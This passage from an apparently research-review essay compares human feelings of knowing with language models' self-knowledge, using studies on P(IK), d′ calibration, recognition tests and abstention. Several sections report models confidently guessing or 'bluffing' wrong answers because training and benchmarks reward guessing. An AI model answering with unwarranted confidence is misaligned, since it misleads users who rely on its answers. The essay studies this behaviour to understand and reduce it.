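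The evidence is less clear for naming ordinary objects from descriptions. In *Before the Word*, Fernando Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects and found that their activations contained some information about the objects' names. Cárdenas Piepereit then compared how consistent these activations were for objects a model named correctly and for objects it failed to name even though it could pick out the right description. In one model, the activations seemed less consistent for the objects it failed to name, but this result depended on how the data were analysed. Another model showed no clear deficit, and the third had too few suitable cases to tell.

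### Predicting knowledge before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they know an answer, which none of the tests above involves. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers were correct. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

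A 52-billion-parameter model's predictions separated new trivia questions it could usually answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. After training on trivia alone, the predictions worked less well on most other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.61 for predicting the last word of a passage.

A model might succeed at this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that had learned from different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly:

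| | Questions only A answered correctly | Questions only B answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A's average prediction | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| B's average prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model gave higher predictions for the questions it could answer itself, so the predictions contain some information about the particular model. But the difference is only about six percentage points, which suggests that much of the predictions' success comes from how hard the questions are in general.

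A model's predictions about whether it can answer a question can also become outdated when it learns new facts. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Before further training, the AUROC of these judgments ranged from 0.52 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested to 0.82 in the largest. They then trained seven models on new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but the judgments of six became less accurate. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Further training on the judgments raised it to 0.79.

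This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's judgment depends directly on its current knowledge, because the judgment should then have changed as the model learned new facts. It better fits Koriat's view that people infer what they know from indirect signs. But training a model only to answer questions may also have made it worse at answering "yes" or "no". Fu and colleagues stress that their method doesn't test whether models use the same process as people.

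### Fine-tuning models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked each trivia question in one conversation and asked in another whether the model knew the answer. This stops a model from basing its judgment on an answer it has just given. Their measure of self-knowledge is

d′ = z(share of correctly answered questions it claims to know) − z(share of wrongly answered questions it claims to know)

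where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that claims to know everything, or nothing, gains no credit for doing so. The table gives both shares, calculated from the accuracy and error rates in the study.

| Model | Claimed to know: answered correctly | Claimed to know: answered wrongly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
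| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The three commercial models had some ability to tell what they knew, but each claimed to know the answers to more than half of the questions it got wrong. Their accuracy was between 85% and 93%, so the questions they got wrong but claimed to know were a fairly small share of the total.

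To improve self-knowledge, Park and colleagues made many copies of a model, each with slightly different random changes to its parameters. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another for accurately judging whether it knew the answer. The researchers then shifted the original model towards the copies that scored best and repeated the process. This raised d′ in all five open models they trained. The improvement carried over to a different prompt that asked the question only once and allowed the model to reply "I don't know". Qwen 2.5 3B's choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge on 78% of questions, up from 60% before training.

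The improvement could come from familiarity with the question. To test this, Park and colleagues first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They argue that familiarity with the question can't explain the increase because the events couldn't have been in the model's original training data.

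However, the model could have seen these questions when the researchers taught it the facts. They trained it on half of the questions, and it then answered about half of the test questions correctly. This suggests that the test included both halves, in which case the questions it could answer would mostly be ones it had already seen. It could then have used a question's familiarity to judge whether it knew the answer. Ruling this out would take questions with familiar parts but answers the model has never learned, similar to Reder and Ritter's problem 25 × 39.

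Comparisons between models need care too, because a d′ of this kind can depend on how well a model does the task as well as on how well it judges itself. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes measures from psychology that try to separate the two. The survey reports that studies disagree about how well models monitor their own knowledge, and cites evidence that models hallucinate with high certainty across different tasks.

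### Withholding an answer

The model differs from a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state mainly in that the person usually notices the failure. No word seems right to them, so they withhold an answer and keep searching. In the cueing experiments, the model produces a wrong first token and completes the answer from there. Its uncertainty at that token often indicates a likely error, but ordinary decoding picks a token anyway.

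The tests exaggerate this contrast. WikiProfile's prompts required only a short answer, and its scoring excluded the few replies in which a model didn't attempt one. Some models abstain when they have the option, as Gemma 4 did for many of the athletes in Brzezinka's study. To resemble a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state, a model would have to withhold its answer, predict that a cue would help it produce the answer, and then produce it when given the cue. Each of these studies tested only one or two of abstention, prediction and cueing.

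Many of the models' errors are closer to Koriat's example of someone who answers "Liechtenstein" when the correct answer is "Andorra". That person may know both names, but has no reason to keep searching once one comes to mind. Gemma's answer of "BMW" is similar. Gemma could rank the correct maker above BMW when both were available, but "BMW" was by far its most probable reply.

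## Theoretical arguments about how far the two systems correspond

A person who answers "Liechtenstein" and a model that answers "BMW" could be making seemingly similar mistakes for different reasons. A sceptic can point to five possible differences between the two systems: what kind of thing they remember, whether one process or two produces the results, why they guess, what they do before they answer, and whether familiarity feels like anything.

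### Events and general knowledge

Recollection in the strict sense is memory of an event. A model that gives a person's birthplace produces a general fact, without referring to any occasion when the fact appeared in training. Attribute recall may therefore be a poor counterpart for recollection, and experiments with word lists may reveal little about attribute recall.

One reply is to use different human evidence. Judging whether a name is famous, or saying what its bearer does for a living, also depends on general knowledge. The false-fame experiments, the diaries of failures to place a face, and the case of ME all involve people who seem familiar although the facts about them are missing, so they resemble the Karpathy example much more closely than experiments with word lists do. But most of the evidence that familiarity and recollection are separate processes comes from memory for studied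 items. Anyone who compares models with people judging famous names cannot use much of that evidence, and has to show separately that recognizing a name and recalling facts about its bearer are different processes.

Models may have an episodic memory outside their parameters. In *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, Li and Li (2024) conjecture that the parameters correspond to Tulving's semantic memory and the prompt to his episodic memory. They argue that training can store a date only as one more fact, whereas the prompt preserves the order in which information appeared.

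A prompt can contain particular events, such as what the user wrote three messages ago, but the model can attend to all of that text while it answers. This makes it more like a person who still has the study list in front of them than one remembering it. Tulving also thought of episodic memory as re-experiencing a past moment, which the order of words in a prompt doesn't provide.

### Recognition tests run on models

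If the prompt is a kind of episodic memory, researchers can test recognition by putting a study list in it. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a list that paired made-up objects with made-up locations. They then asked about the studied pairs and about new pairs of studied items. Each item appeared in between 1 and 20 pairs. The researchers measured the model's evidence that a pair was old from the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

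evidence = log [P(old) / P(new)]

They counted any value above zero as an "old" response. The table compares the two extremes, in a test with 9,800 questions across all levels:

| | Items in 1 pair each | Items in 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs called old | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| New combinations called old | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Average evidence, studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average evidence, new combinations | −4.7 | about 0 |

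When the items appeared in more pairs, the model accepted far more combinations that weren't on the list. The evidence rose for studied pairs too, as expected if familiar parts make any pair seem more familiar. The false acceptances resemble people's misplaced confidence about 25 × 39 and the results of a human experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, in which false recognition rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairs per item went from one to four.

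The figure for the highest level should be treated with some caution, because 20 objects and 20 locations make only 400 different pairs, and the model studied 400 pairs at that level. No new combinations would remain unless some studied pairs were repeats or the test used other items. But the trend doesn't depend on that level alone, since false recognition began to rise at three pairs per item. False recognition also rose during the test as the prompt grew longer, from 13% of new combinations in the first group of questions to 65% in the last.

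Another of their tests supported the comparison less. After studying words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", people often falsely recognize "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted 11% of these unstudied but related words, against 5% of other new words, but two smaller models, from Meta and Mistral, rejected them all. Cao and colleagues stress that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

In an earlier study, *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) put the list into the model's parameters instead. Orhan trained 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing them each sentence one to three times, and counted recognition as correct when a model predicted a studied sentence better than a new one. One exposure was generally enough for near-perfect accuracy. Accuracy remained very high even when the new sentence differed from the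 studied one by a single word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation".

Recall was harder, and most models needed three exposures to a sentence before they could complete it almost perfectly from its first half. When Orhan then trained one of the models, GPT-J, on news articles, its recall dropped sharply within about ten updates, while its recognition declined much less. For sequences of random words, recall fell to chance, but the model still predicted the studied sequences better than new ones.

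These results partly answer the objection about events. A model's parameters can retain a trace of a particular sentence, which is close to familiarity in Yonelinas and colleagues' strict sense. But Orhan didn't test whether the model retained anything about the occasion on which it saw the sentence, such as which sentences came before. Familiarity therefore has a reasonable counterpart in the parameters, but recollection still lacks one. The recognition test was also lenient, because Orhan compared the two predictions and the model never had to judge a sentence old or new.

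### One strength with two thresholds

A single process could produce Orhan's results. Suppose a model recognizes a name if the name's strength in memory is above 1, and can recall the person's birthplace if the strength is above 2. It will recognize a name with a strength of 1.5 but fail to recall the birthplace. If later training weakens a name from 2.5 to 1.5, the model will lose the birthplace but still recognize the name. Orhan found this pattern for sentences, and it is all that claim A requires.

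Tulving proposed a similar model of human memory. As Li and Li summarize it, retrieval combines information from the stored trace with information present at the time of retrieval. Together they must pass a lower threshold to produce a sense of familiarity and a higher one to produce the item's name, so a better cue can make up for a weak trace. In the example, a passage that adds 0.8 to a strength of 1.5 would be enough for the model to produce the birthplace. A single strength could therefore also explain why a model produces some facts only in a favourable context (claim D).

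*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same on nonexistent concepts as on rare ones, as one would expect if invented names lie at the bottom of the same scale. But a model's activations can differ even when its answers are similar. Qwen's activations separated real Polish names from invented ones, although it got most of the real ones wrong.

Each fact a model knows about a person presumably has its own strength, contrary to the simplest version of this account, in which one number per name determines everything. Under that version, if an occupation needed a strength of 1.7 and a birthplace 2, a model could never know someone's birthplace without also knowing their occupation, and a single exception would refute this. A more plausible version treats a name's familiarity as the total or average of the strengths of its facts, so the familiarity signal would summarize what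 the model can recall. This version predicts that names that occur often but with few facts attached will seem unfamiliar.

A single strength can explain most of the intervention results. Adding Gemma 2's unknown-entity latent raised abstention and reduced the attention that retrieval depends on, as expected if both rely on the same strength. Copying the known-entity latent at its natural value didn't improve recall, but that latent could reflect the strength without affecting it. When steered, Gemma 4 wrote biographies of invented athletes. No increase in strength could retrieve facts about people who don't exist, but steering might have lowered the threshold for answering. If the model normally answers when the strength is above 1, and steering lowers this threshold to 0, it will answer questions about a name with a strength of 0.5.

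The same model had a separate refusal direction that affected unfamiliar names but not famous ones. This direction may not be a second process, because a slightly higher threshold would also stop the model from answering about weakly familiar names without affecting strongly familiar ones. That explanation requires a familiarity strength and a threshold, but only one kind of memory.

Gottesman and Geva's result is harder for a single-strength account to explain. After they trained a model on one subject, its accuracy on a selected group of other entities roughly halved, while the knowledge signal at those entities' names stayed level. A single strength with fixed thresholds can't produce this. A defender of the account could say that training raised the threshold for recall, and accuracy returned when the researchers bypassed some later layers, which suggests a problem with extracting the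 facts. But if training can impair extraction without changing the strength at the name, then extraction is effectively a separate step. This supports a distinction between recognizing a name and extracting facts about it, but it doesn't show that the model has separate memories for names and facts.

### Training that rewards guessing

Models may give confident wrong answers because their training rewards guessing, with familiarity playing little part. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

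Their argument has two parts. The first concerns models trained only to predict text, and shows that such models should make errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a particular birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how many birthdays it won't have seen, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of observations that occur only once indicates how much remains unobserved. Under simplifying assumptions, and for a model whose probabilities are well calibrated, this gives

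error rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing pays even when p is 1/365. They propose stating a confidence level, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

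p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that is 60% likely to be right should abstain, since answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can also reward invention over admitting ignorance.

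This argument doesn't involve familiarity, and it applies to text predictors regardless of their internal circuits. It fits Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen well, since they answered questions about every name. But it can't by itself explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about Karpathy and abstained on one about Josh Batson. The same training produced both responses, so the model must have used something that differed between the names.

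An experiment from 2024 suggests how training and familiarity might work together. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They treated a question as unfamiliar if the original model usually got it wrong. The versions differed only in the answers they learned to give:

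| Training answers | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" about equally often |

The third version is an important control because it learned to output "I don't know" as often as the second version, but did not learn when that answer was appropriate.

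Kang and colleagues found the same influence with rewards. The model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability p of being right was worth 5p − 3 points on average. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, guessing was always at least as good, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, guessing was better only if p was above 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained.

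Training therefore determines what a model does with a question it can't answer, but the model needs some internal signal to identify those questions. The experiment doesn't show that this signal is familiarity in the strict sense, because the researchers defined "unfamiliar" by failed recall. A model could use a name's familiarity to estimate roughly how likely it is to answer correctly, and this would usually work. The estimate would fail when the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the requested fact, and claim C would describe that failure. If this is right, training a model to abstain on such names should reduce its errors without making the names less familiar.

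### Searching, checking and stopping

A person who can't answer immediately may keep searching, reject the candidates that come to mind, and eventually give up. A language model that answers directly can't adjust how much computation it does this way. It uses the same number of layers for a question about Einstein as for one about an obscure chemist, and then has to produce a token.

Kalai and colleagues regard producing one token at a time as no more significant than people speaking one word at a time. This is reasonable, because "I don't know" is also made of tokens, so a model that must produce tokens doesn't have to invent a birthday. But they explicitly set computation aside, and the more important difference is how much work each system can do before its first word.

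Reasoning before the answer reduces this difference. The model can write down several candidates, compare them and spend longer on hard questions, and this recovers some facts that models otherwise fail to produce. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. That worked because the letters were available to check, but reasoning cannot confirm a birthday that the model never learned unless the model can look it up.

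Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it lacks the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, although it answered slightly fewer correctly (22% against 24%). Both models could reason before answering, so being able to check an answer evidently doesn't determine what a model does when the check fails.

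Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument. They gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more when abstaining earned more. But when the scoring was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer and gaining 1 for a correct one, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. They did better with a simple check that had the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. These models date from 2025, and SimpleQA concentrates on obscure facts, so newer models may well abstain more appropriately on ordinary questions.

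Partial knowledge makes it harder for a model to decline to answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline, while one with a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer. Haiku was in a similar position with Karpathy, since it seems to have had information about his field but not the titles of his papers.

A longer search can even make answers worse. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models sometimes reinforce their errors by reflecting on them badly, and that their final answers can contradict their reasoning. People have a related problem, because retrieving wrong fragments can strengthen their feeling of knowing. The contrast with people is therefore strongest for a model that answers directly, and much weaker for a reasoning model also trained to abstain.

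### Familiarity as a feeling

Human familiarity is an experience. The man on the bus feels familiar to the passenger, and psychologists treat feelings of knowing as subjective states. The evidence from language models concerns only how the models function, and it does not show that a model feels anything when it processes Karpathy's name.

Experience is central to Tulving's theory, in which, as Li and Li describe it, each kind of memory has its own form of consciousness. Episodic memory involves awareness of oneself in the past, semantic memory involves awareness of what one knows, and procedural memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, involves neither. If these forms of consciousness are part of the memories themselves, a language model might reproduce the behaviour associated with a memory without having that memory. Li and Li speculate that consciousness might emerge in models with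 much longer prompts, but they acknowledge there is no evidence of this yet.

The four claims about models don't depend on such speculation. Each is about what a system recognizes, recalls or answers, so it can be tested without settling whether the system has experiences. Much of the human evidence doesn't rely on reports of experience either. For example, Jacoby's exclusion test infers familiarity from the mistakes people make, not from their descriptions of how a word feels.

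However, the feeling of familiarity may also help people check their memories. People with déjà vu can notice that a place feels familiar and conclude that the feeling must be wrong. If people can question familiarity because they experience it, a system without the experience might be worse at checking its answers. Researchers could test for the functional part of this ability by changing a model's familiarity signal for a name and asking whether the name is familiar, instead of asking for facts about the entity. An accurate report would suggest that the model can use the signal for more than deciding whether to answer, but it wouldn't show that the model feels anything. Claims that models have "metacognition", the ability to monitor and control their own thinking, don't settle this because, as Liu and colleagues note, researchers often use the word for any model that reviews and revises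 its output.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bluffing

A model's invented answers are usually called "hallucinations". The term has become so common that the Cambridge Dictionary chose it as word of the year, according to *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*. In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, but a model that gets a birthday wrong hasn't misperceived anything. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience.

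"Confabulation" seems a better fit because it concerns memory rather than perception. But it can also wrongly suggest a damaged memory. Confabulating patients usually have one, whereas a model may invent a birthday simply because the date was never in its training text.

Some researchers also use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines it as a type of hallucination in which a model lacks the knowledge to answer and gives arbitrary or inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly. DeepSeek giving three different birthdays for Kalai is a clear example. A model that always said Obama was born in Chicago would be wrong, but it would not be confabulating in this sense.

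Kalai and colleagues offer another comparison, to students who bluff in exams. A student who bluffs has little confidence in the answer, whereas a confabulating patient does not know that the answer is false. "Bluffing" and "confabulation" therefore imply different things about what happens before the error. Findings by Cheang and colleagues suggest that models make both kinds of error, at least judging by their probabilities. The probabilities were spread out when a model guessed, as one might expect of a bluff, but concentrated when its error came from a real association.
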